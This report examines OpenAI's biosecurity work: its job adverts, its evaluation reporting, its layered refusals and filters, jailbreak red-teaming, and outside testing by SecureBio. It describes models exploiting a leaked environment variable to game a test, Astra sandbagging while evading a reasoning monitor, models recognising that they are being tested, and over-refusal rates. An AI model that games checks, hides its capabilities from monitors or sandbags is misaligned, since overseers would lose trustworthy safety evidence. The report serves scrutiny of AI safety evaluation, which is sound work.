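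Silicon Canals thought the hiring itself could weaken outside scrutiny. Specialists in these weapons are scarce, many of them work for governments and international bodies, and AI companies can pay far more. If enough of them leave, public institutions may lose the ability to check what the companies tell them. The worry is reasonable for Anthropic's vacancy but less so for OpenAI's, which was for an engineer. But governments also need AI engineers, and according to The Next Web, fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs go into government.

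One remedy is for companies to publish enough about their tests for others to find mistakes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reporting after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. They cited businesses that had misled the public with their own research, including tobacco companies and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars.

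STREAM is a checklist of 28 items for reports on chemical and biological tests. Some cover basic facts, such as how many questions a test has, who marked the answers, which version of the model was tested and how well human experts did. Under others, a company should explain which results would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen it. This would partly answer Hare's complaint about secrecy without giving attackers the questions.

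*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant items for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

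None of the three companies gave an example question or a full account of how it got the best performance from its model. An example would have been easy to provide. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) had recommended including one with the hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed.

Reed and colleagues also found a case in which OpenAI's choice of method hid an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which OpenAI has since used for GPT-5.4 and Astra, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had not explained that the format might make a difference, so a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better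 than o1 at solving virology problems.

These scores have limits. All three markers had helped to write STREAM, some of the marking was a matter of judgement, and the reports came out before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment and thought that reporting was generally becoming more detailed. STREAM also measures only how well a company describes a test, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly.

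OpenAI's later reports cover more of the checklist, including warning scores and details of the human experts. They still lack the item on what would have changed the conclusion, since OpenAI has not said which biological results would take a model out of High.

Outside testers can catch things that a published report leaves out. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under AEF-1, a set of rules on independence and transparency. It has published reports separately from the companies and plans to do so again when openness requires it. But SecureBio also supplied the virology test that OpenAI uses, so its assessment is not entirely independent of OpenAI's methods. Government testers have access to classified knowledge that neither SecureBio nor OpenAI has.

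These outside testers all depend on the company for access to an unreleased model. OpenAI's governance framework says that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The EU's code requires independent outside evaluation unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by an international group of researchers, concludes that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Outside testing can therefore make it harder for a company to hide or misread a result, but it can't yet establish whether a model is safe.

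### Exaggeration and publicity

Some critics believe that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called this a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article cited in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She argued that such talk draws attention away from harm the companies are already doing, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" as marketing while neglecting everyday failures of its chatbot.

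Neither was talking about OpenAI's vacancy, and an advert that was mostly the company's standard text would have been an unlikely way to seek publicity. Anthropic's job titles are more dramatic, but the company told Axios that it names the exact harm to find the right candidates. Silicon Canals argued more plausibly that hiring a weapons expert signals seriousness about safety better than a policy paper could. A company can benefit from that impression even if it hired the person for good reasons.

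Another objection is that the danger is exaggerated, and the best evidence for this comes from the history of weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet Union sent detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan. The staff could not produce the weapon until some of the scientists who had designed it came to work alongside them, and the whole effort took five years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the necessary skill belongs to teams rather than individuals, and that people can't write it down for a chatbot to repeat. A novice also can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. Designing an agent is only the first of several stages, each of which needs different expertise.

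The laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure supports this view, as does the rarity of attacks. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and suggests that campaign groups have an incentive to dwell on worst cases.

Other specialists think the companies focus on the wrong people. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, wrote an article that the defence analyst Al Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They welcomed the companies' attention to pandemics but thought the field had fixed on a lone terrorist with a virus and was neglecting governments and organised groups. Their criticism applies directly to OpenAI, whose High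 level covers only help given to novices.

Strong historical evidence shows that these weapons have been hard to make, but it can't establish how hard they will be to make in future. Soviet factories were trying to produce weapons on an industrial scale, and they had no adviser to consult at every step. *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, an article from the University of Cambridge, argues that AI may not transform the risk but could gradually reduce the practical skill needed as laboratory work becomes more automated and standardised. A working group of the OPCW, which has no AI product to sell, reached a similar view about chemistry.

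People in the industry reject the charge that their warnings are publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, whose public warning about AI attracted political attention in September 2026, denied that such fears were a "marketing stunt". That month a Google DeepMind researcher also warned that information used to make a vaccine could help to create a bioweapon, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). These statements are evidence that some insiders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that the danger is large, since people can be sincerely wrong about the power of what they are building.

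Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to be based on observing what scientists can do with AI tools and where they get stuck. A researcher hired to make OpenAI's tests more valid could help provide that evidence, including evidence that the fears are overblown.

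## Who does the preventing: the safeguards and the other jobs

The researcher OpenAI advertised for in March 2026 was to measure what its models could help an attacker do. To reduce that danger, OpenAI relies on a set of safeguards, which it must have in place before it releases a model at the High level. In 2025 and 2026 it advertised for several of the people who would design, run and test these safeguards.

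The most senior job was Research Lead. The lead would oversee all the safeguards, which OpenAI called an "end-to-end mitigation stack", and would keep stress-testing them as threats changed.

OpenAI builds its safeguards in layers because it expects each of them to fail sometimes. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers and the model refuses two-thirds of such requests. With one try at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 1 in 59,000. With five independent tries at each, it rises to about one in four. Refusals therefore protect much better if something else limits the number of tries.

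OpenAI presents this reasoning as a hypothesis. It may apply less to newer models, because an attacker would need fewer exchanges with a model that could plan and carry out a long task from a single request.

### Refusals and where to draw the line

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains its models to decline requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, or to give only the harmless part of an answer, which it calls a safe completion. The hard cases are "dual-use" requests, which could serve either legitimate science or an attack.

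The model policy manager's job was to decide which requests belong in which group. OpenAI wanted a taxonomy of chemical and biological risks that would shape the training data, the tests and the automatic monitoring. An error in the taxonomy could weaken several safeguards at once. If it classed a dangerous topic as harmless, the model would learn to answer questions about it and the filters would let the answers through.

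OpenAI checks the trained behaviour with the filters off, using prompts it kept out of training. The table gives the share of prompts each model handled as OpenAI wanted.

| Model | Severe risk: safe response | Dual-use: safe response | Harmless: no needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
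| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month as the vacancy reports, needlessly refused about three in ten of the harmless requests. Ordinary users would have met fewer refusals, since most don't ask about advanced biology, but biologists could have found the model frustrating. By July, OpenAI had nearly eliminated the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, though that model gave slightly more unsafe answers. Astra then did much better on the dangerous requests and only slightly worse on the harmless ones, so a company can make a model safer without an equal loss of usefulness.

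Astra also resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) better than Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology and Astra refused 97.3%, again with the filters off. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI had used automated attackers to write prompts that would beat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those.

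### Filters on conversations

The second layer is software that monitors the conversation. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second AI model compares the answer with OpenAI's taxonomy and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. Conversations about other subjects, such as baking bread, should never reach the second model, and this keeps the system affordable to run for hundreds of millions of users.

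With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a third kind of check to its two more capable models, Sol and Terra. It monitors the model's internal calculations while the model is writing. If patterns in those calculations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether to block it.

OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the filters so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both. Its figures for the filters show how hard it is to make checks independent. On a deliberately difficult set of biological examples, the system caught 87.7% from the prompts, 89.7% from the answers, and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the example, two independent checks would have missed only about 1.3%. These missed 5.2%, about four times as many, presumably because an example that is hard to recognise from the prompt is often hard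 to recognise from the answer too.

The filters are stricter than the model's own refusals, and this hinders legitimate scientists. For example, they restrict the general public's access to help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, which vaccine researchers also need. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the filters block harmless conversations about biology, so outsiders can see how much the system catches but not how much legitimate work it interrupts.

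### Accounts and vetted scientists

Refusals and filters mostly apply to one conversation at a time. Account enforcement, the next layer, is meant to catch people who keep trying. When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter filters, cut off the most advanced biological help, or suspend or ban the user. For accounts it considers high-risk, it can also switch Astra to a more cautious setting, which declines a wider range of dual-use requests.

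Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. That company can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is a "coarse tool" that may flag valuable defensive work. For example, a virologist's questions over a month could look much like a patient attacker's.

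OpenAI addresses this problem with a programme called Trusted Access for Biology Research, which replaced an earlier one for the life sciences. OpenAI checks an organisation and its intended use, and can then give it some dual-use help that the public doesn't get. It continues to monitor use and still blocks the most dangerous categories. The programme is for organisations, whereas individuals can apply for the company's equivalent in cybersecurity. A biologist at a university with a good compliance office is therefore likely to get access more easily than one who works alone or at a small institution.

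The product policy manager would write the rules for enforcement and access. OpenAI wanted someone who would judge risk by "actor, environment, and trajectory" as well as by the wording of a prompt. This means asking who the user is, what institution oversees the work and how the requests have changed over time. The manager would also write instructions for reviewers, decide how doubtful cases reach an expert, and help decide how OpenAI vets organisations and when it rechecks them. The CBRN abuse investigator, whose post OpenAI advertised in the week of the March reports, would investigate the users themselves.

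All these layers depend on the model staying on OpenAI's computers. A thief who copied it could run it without the filters or account checks and could try to train the refusals out of it. High status therefore also requires strong security, including limits on what data can leave the network and programmes to detect intruders and disloyal staff. For Astra, OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly, which mostly inconveniences its own researchers.

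### People who attack the safeguards

OpenAI also employs people to find weaknesses in its protections before others do. Its biosafety red-teaming specialist was to plan tests of how a determined person might misuse a model, assess the results and use them to fix the protections. The specialist would also run the company's "bio bounty" programmes, which offer awards to outside researchers who find weaknesses. The duties include keeping the challenge questions up to date, recruiting experts, and reviewing each eligible submission for severity and novelty before OpenAI makes an award.

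Much of the search for jailbreaks is automated. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. Four private firms, given access from 3 June 2026, also attacked the safeguards. They could read the second-stage filter's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which no ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI reports that before launch it dealt with everything the firms found.

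The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar access and found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them. These jailbreaks concerned cybersecurity, and OpenAI also used hacking tasks to measure how much its own best jailbreak could achieve. The biological filters scored better than the cyber filters in OpenAI's tests (94.8% against 80.6%), but the two share a design, so the institute's results are a reason for caution about both. The results provide little direct evidence about biology, where the evidence from outside the company comes mainly from SecureBio.

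### Which jobs need a biologist

OpenAI did not ask for subject knowledge in the March advert, but it wanted it from both policy managers and the red-teaming specialist because they decide what counts as dangerous. The March researcher and the Research Lead were to build and run technical systems, and OpenAI put machine learning first for those jobs. That makes sense for the researcher, who could rely on colleagues for the science.

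The lack of a required biosecurity background is more awkward for the Research Lead, whom OpenAI expected to make "decisive calls on technical trade-offs within the bio risk domain". Choosing how strict a filter should be also determines which experiments scientists can get help with. A lead without that background would have to rely heavily on the policy managers, and the advert does not make clear who would decide if they disagreed.

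### What SecureBio found in GPT-5.5

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that supplied OpenAI's virology test, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test, more than twice the experts' average. SecureBio found that, across four written tests, this version beat every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

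Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the models. They found that GPT-5.5 would usually discuss dangerous subjects in general terms but withhold practical detail. They thought this probably limited its value to novices, but an experienced person might still benefit from advice on which line of research to pursue. OpenAI also tries to keep its models from helping experts, and answering in general terms does less to prevent this.

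In several computer-based exercises, GPT-5.5's responses opened with a refusal but then gave part of the solution, or offered a safer alternative that would have served the original purpose. A test that counted those openings as refusals would overstate the model's safety. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. Because it tested the model with the filters off, it could draw no firm conclusion about how well the released product would refuse dangerous requests.

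### The 66% result for GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio again had access to the model with its filters switched off, and also to a helpful-only version. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol set new records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests and outscored every human expert on all four. It scored 68% on questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. It could also rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of the original performance on average.

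One exercise was about the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had seen, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task outright, even without the filters. So trained refusals can hold back a capability that the model has.

After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards themselves with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three groups of prompts:

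- 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which it should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though some come close to the line, and it should answer them for everybody.

Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%. If the 66% figure covers both groups of prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse for the general public, Sol failed to refuse about 135 of 398.

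The 135 answers were not necessarily all dangerous, because BioTIER counts whether a model refuses, and SecureBio has noted that Sol's answers varied in how risky they were. A verified scientist should also be able to ask some of the prompts. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which the model alone responded safely to more than 90% of dangerous prompts and the filters caught nearly 95% of the examples they were tested on. OpenAI and SecureBio probably set different limits on what a model should answer. OpenAI's tests may also resemble its training examples more closely than an outsider's prompts do. In either case, OpenAI's figures measure how well it enforces its own policy, and an outside test is needed to judge whether that policy covers enough.

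OpenAI's July system card summarises SecureBio's capability findings but leaves out the 66%, perhaps because the result came too late. OpenAI published the figure in September, along with a better one for Astra, which refused 82.9% of the prompts SecureBio wanted refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. On the same assumption about the prompts, Astra failed to refuse about 68, half as many as Sol, and refused about seven harmless questions, compared with one or two for Sol. Astra was therefore much better at refusing harmful prompts and only slightly worse at answering harmless ones, though it was still short of the 90% that the best models had reached.

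A single score can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models and repeated some of the tests over three months. By the end, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, without refusing more harmless ones, because Google had added filters. GPT-5.5 Pro refused fewer dangerous prompts than before. Companies can change their filters without releasing a new model, so a system card's description of the safeguards may be out of date three months later.

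BioTIER does not yet cover chemistry, although SecureBio plans to extend it. OpenAI's published refusal and filter scores are also labelled as biology. The safeguards are supposed to stop chemical misuse too, but there is much less public evidence of how well they do.

### Helping the defenders

Even perfect safeguards on OpenAI's models would leave attackers other options. SecureBio found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. It estimated that such models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. OpenAI can delay an attacker who is willing to switch to an open-weight model, but it cannot ban them from using it.

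This is the best argument for the defensive side of OpenAI's work, which aims to make attacks less harmful whichever model the attacker used. In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted developers access to the model for work on pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, sets out the wider plan. Government scientists, national laboratories, universities and selected companies and non-profits would use OpenAI's models to develop treatments and diagnostic tests, spot outbreaks earlier and plan the response. The plan also covers non-drug protection, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air.

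OpenAI can narrow or withdraw a partner's access, and it excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. But the programme gives more people access to strong biological models, and its safety depends on how well OpenAI vets its partners. The policy manager who was to refine that vetting therefore matters to the defensive work as well as to the safeguards.

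Better detection and treatment would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so the work could be worthwhile even if no one attempted an attack with AI. But its benefits will take longer to arrive than those of a filter. OpenAI acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, factories and health services, which it does not control. The plan contains no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, which will make it hard to tell whether defenders are catching up with attackers.

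## The new tests of late 2026 and what became of the post

In September 2026, half a year after the press noticed its vacancy, OpenAI published a good example of the work it had advertised. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, it replaced two of its three biological tests for the Critical level with three new ones. That level covers helping experts develop new threats and doing such work with no human involved. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, so OpenAI did not have to apply the stricter rules for Critical.

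These tests require a model to predict the results of real experiments, unlike the written tests for novices. OpenAI thinks designing a new pathogen is one of the main obstacles for an expert, who would normally have to make many versions and discard the failures. A model that could predict which versions would work could save much of that labour. OpenAI tests this skill on harmless substitutes. For the three new tests, it also reports scores from a helpful-only version of Astra.

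### What the models had to predict

The test that OpenAI kept comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. It concerns adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. A change to the virus's protein shell can stop the shell from packaging DNA properly. The model gets 5,000 variants of the shell, with a measurement of how well each packages DNA, and predicts the measurement for 1,100 others.

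OpenAI scores the predictions by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of the variants matches their actual order. The score is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's predicted and actual rank. If a model ranks five variants but swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, four are out by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the score is 0.8. A perfect order scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

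Astra scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. A simple method using ESM-2, a free AI model of proteins, scored 0.288, so Astra was about three-quarters of the way from that method's score to the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, had scored 0.529.

The first new test uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory measurements for drug discovery, supplied unpublished results for 411 versions of the protein, each with one amino acid changed. Some versions are surprisingly active, and a model would need a good understanding of biology to predict this. The model receives the results for about half the versions and predicts the rest, under three sets of conditions. OpenAI regards the task as a stand-in for designing proteins that make a pathogen more harmful, although SHP2 itself poses no threat.

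The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI considers this task easier than designing something new, so it takes a low score as a sign that a model's Critical capabilities may be limited.

In the second new test, the model predicts which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Many coronaviruses get in by attaching to ACE2, a protein on the cell surface that differs slightly between species. An academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished measurements for three bat coronaviruses and the ACE2 of 35 mammals. The researchers had used artificial particles that could not reproduce, and had not mutated the viral proteins. Reliable predictions would show which viruses deserve closer study, but an attacker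 could also misuse them. Astra's best score was 0.45 on a composite scale, well short of the 0.75 threshold.

The third new test measures how well a model predicts evolution. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry outside their main genome. Researchers let phages and plasmids evolve together for 30 days and sequenced them daily. At each stage the model receives the data so far and estimates how likely every possible mutation is to appear next. These phages cannot infect people, but predicting how a virus will stay infectious as its host's defences change could help someone design a pathogen.

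A lower score is better on this test. If a model gives a probability of *p* to a mutation that then happens, its penalty is −ln *p*, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The threshold is 9.40, and Astra's best score was 12.58. If these are average penalties per mutation, a model at the threshold would typically give the mutations that occurred a probability of about one in 12,000, while Astra gave them about one in 290,000 and would have needed to give them about 24 times as much to reach the threshold. The probabilities are tiny because the model has to spread them over so many possible mutations.

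| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 | not reported | 0.529 |
| SHP2 function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage and plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | not reported |

OpenAI uses the better of Astra's two scores. The helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one on SHP2 and only slightly better on the other two new tests, so refusals probably weren't what limited Astra's scores. The differences between the two versions also give a rough idea of the noise in the scores. On the coronavirus test, the gap between Astra and Sol is too small to mean much.

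### How far to trust the thresholds

OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary. For the three new tests, it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says of each that setting a threshold "is difficult". For the AAV test, introduced earlier, it cites guidance from experts inside and outside the company.

These thresholds rest on weaker evidence than those for novices, which OpenAI based on scientists' own answers to the test questions. For the new Critical-level tests, 14 experts only gave their opinions on what score should cause concern. That is a small group even for an opinion survey, and OpenAI has not published their individual answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed. A threshold would be more persuasive if the experts had all suggested about 0.60 than if their answers had ranged from 0.30 to 0.90.

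The evolution test has the best-supported threshold of the three new tests, because OpenAI based it partly on how well a simple statistical method would do, rather than just picking a round number. The method identifies genes and positions that mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment and predicts that they will mutate again. Astra did not reach the threshold.

Nobody knows how a score on any of the four tests relates to real danger. A model with an *R*² of 0.60 on SHP2 might be no use to someone designing a pathogen, while one with 0.45 might already save an expert months of work. Random error in the laboratory measurements also limits how high any model can score. If that limit were 0.65 for one of the tests, a threshold of 0.60 would be close to the highest possible score. OpenAI could check this by repeating some of the experiments, or by asking specialists to attempt the tests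 with the best available software. The specialists' scores would also let it compare models with people.

The conclusion about Astra would hold even if the thresholds were slightly lower. The coronavirus threshold would have to fall by 40%, from 0.75 to 0.45, before Astra reached it. Astra came closest to the AAV threshold, which it would have reached if that threshold had been 12% lower. OpenAI says it expects to change both its methods and its thresholds, and that it is working with specialists to update the data and cover other routes to harm.

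The choice of tests is a greater weakness. All four measure prediction as an aid to design, although OpenAI also lists creative thinking among the obstacles at the Critical level. None tests whether a model could run the whole process without a human, the other half of the definition. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, found progress that these scores do not reflect. The helpful-only Astra rebuilt biological AI tools from published papers and reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. Both versions of Astra that SecureBio tested also designed plausible proteins within its time and computing limits, which no earlier model in its tests had done.

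### The answer in a variable's name

One of the two retired tests, on protein binding, had a flaw that the score alone would not have revealed. In each problem, the model was given five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and had to identify the ones that did. Only one of the five worked, but this was meant to be hidden from the model. The test's designers had also chosen candidates that all scored well in AlphaFold 2, a widely used AI system for predicting protein structures, so a model could not simply pick the one with the best score.

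OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of its models had worked out how many proteins were correct. They did so from an environment variable, a named setting that a model can read if it can use the computer running the test. This variable's name contained "single_true".

That clue made guessing much easier. Without it, each of the five proteins could be right or wrong, which makes 32 possible answers, and a random guess finds exactly the right set about 3% of the time. With it, there is only one right protein to pick out of five, so a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. OpenAI had set the threshold for concern at 30%, so a model could be expected to score two-thirds of that by using the variable's name and guessing, without any knowledge of biology.

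The researcher in OpenAI's advert was supposed to prevent this sort of problem. The questions were private, the laboratory results behind them were genuine, and the software was working. The published scores would not have aroused suspicion either, since Sol got 7.6% and Astra got 0.0%, both far below 30%. But for a model that found the variable, the test partly measured how thoroughly it searched its surroundings. More capable agents search more thoroughly, so a test can lose its validity from one generation of models to the next, even if nobody changes it.

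In the bicycle-wheel example, missing photographs made a model look less capable than it was. The leaked clue would make a model look more capable than it is, which is safer because it would at worst cause a false alarm. But it could still mislead the company later. If one model used the clue and the next did not, or if someone renamed the variable between the two tests, the second model would seem less dangerous than the first.

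Astra's 0.0% is also odd, because random guessing would have produced about 15 correct answers if the test had one problem for each of its 492 binding spots. Getting none right suggests that Astra answered in a way that could not succeed, for example by always naming several proteins. If so, the score may be weak evidence of what Astra knows about binding. OpenAI does not explain the score, but it was retiring the test anyway.

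The other retired test asked models to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. A model won a contest if its design beat one from Ledidi, a free design program, and the threshold was a win rate of 90%. Astra won 62 of the 550 contests (11.27%), and Sol had won 13.7%.

Other AI models, mainly from a family called BPNet, graded this test by estimating how strongly the proteins would bind to the DNA. Nobody made the DNA in a laboratory to check. OpenAI realised that a model could improve its score by learning to exploit BPNet's mistakes, and that this would become harder to distinguish from real progress in biology. The three new tests avoid the problem because they compare the model's predictions with laboratory results, which should also stay out of training data until the scientists publish them.

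Astra was far from the threshold on both retired tests, so OpenAI did not have the incentive companies sometimes have to drop a test that a model is about to fail. OpenAI also reported the results one last time and described the tests' flaws, which it could have left out without anyone noticing.

### If a model hides what it can do

OpenAI found the leaked clue by reading its models' reasoning on the problems. That method depends on models writing down their reasoning honestly, and OpenAI has evidence that Astra could avoid doing so. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system monitored Astra's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on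 purpose. With Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them.

OpenAI had told the model to cheat, so the experiment shows only that Astra can hide poor effort. When OpenAI merely mentioned the monitoring, Astra did not conceal its behavior on these questions. Nothing indicates that it held back on the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Its policy of assuming a higher score when a model sandbags helps only if someone detects the sandbagging.

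The problem affects the Critical-level tests most, because OpenAI relies on low scores to keep a model out of that category. If a model deliberately failed a High-level test, little would change, since OpenAI already treats its best models as High.

### GPT-6.2 and the newest experiments

The four tests stayed in use through the autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October with a new version of the company's biology model, lists all of them. It also lists TroubleshootingBench, one of the two novice-level tests that OpenAI had been thinking of retiring.

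On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities and for "additional informational assessments". OpenAI again placed both models at High in biology and chemistry. It had been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since the summer but still used the High and Critical levels in November.

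In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that scores had slipped a little on the High-level biological tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the models belonged at Critical in biology, but was not confident, and worried that they might be sandbagging. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. This is a reason to interpret small declines cautiously, but it is not evidence that the model failed any biology question on purpose.

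The additional assessments begin to fill the gaps in the four main tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of them:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for solving prediction problems in biology. OpenAI grades the accuracy and the novelty of each method separately, because an original idea may not work and a method that works may be a standard one.
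- In a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research, the model plans and runs several weeks of genetic work on three harmless organisms. It operates the instruments, recovers from mistakes and interprets the data without any human guidance.

The simulated laboratory is the closest OpenAI has come to testing the second half of the Critical definition. It assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility and cannot include every way real equipment and cells can go wrong. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it. Bio-Probe is also exploratory, and with only 21 results, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score.

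To test creative thinking in a different way, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts. The experts worked in a secure setting and shared the details with nobody outside the group. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It had trouble combining known concepts into anything new.

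That is reassuring, but the exercise imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for ideas. The Critical level is about helping experts, who would ask better questions and could recognise a promising answer. An expert who spent weeks developing an idea with the model might get more out of it. The secrecy is justified, since a published list of the model's best ideas could be dangerous, but outsiders have to take the two experts' word for the result.

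### A regression that outsiders caught

SecureBio's work on the same model shows a clear silent regression, this time in a safeguard. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes tests on several versions of the model. In the exercise on DNA suppliers' checks, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request even with OpenAI's filters switched off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

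The versions with the full set of filters blocked every request throughout. Someone testing only the finished product would therefore have missed that one of its two layers of protection had almost disappeared for this task. SecureBio pointed out that this layer still matters because an attacker might get past the filters and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users.

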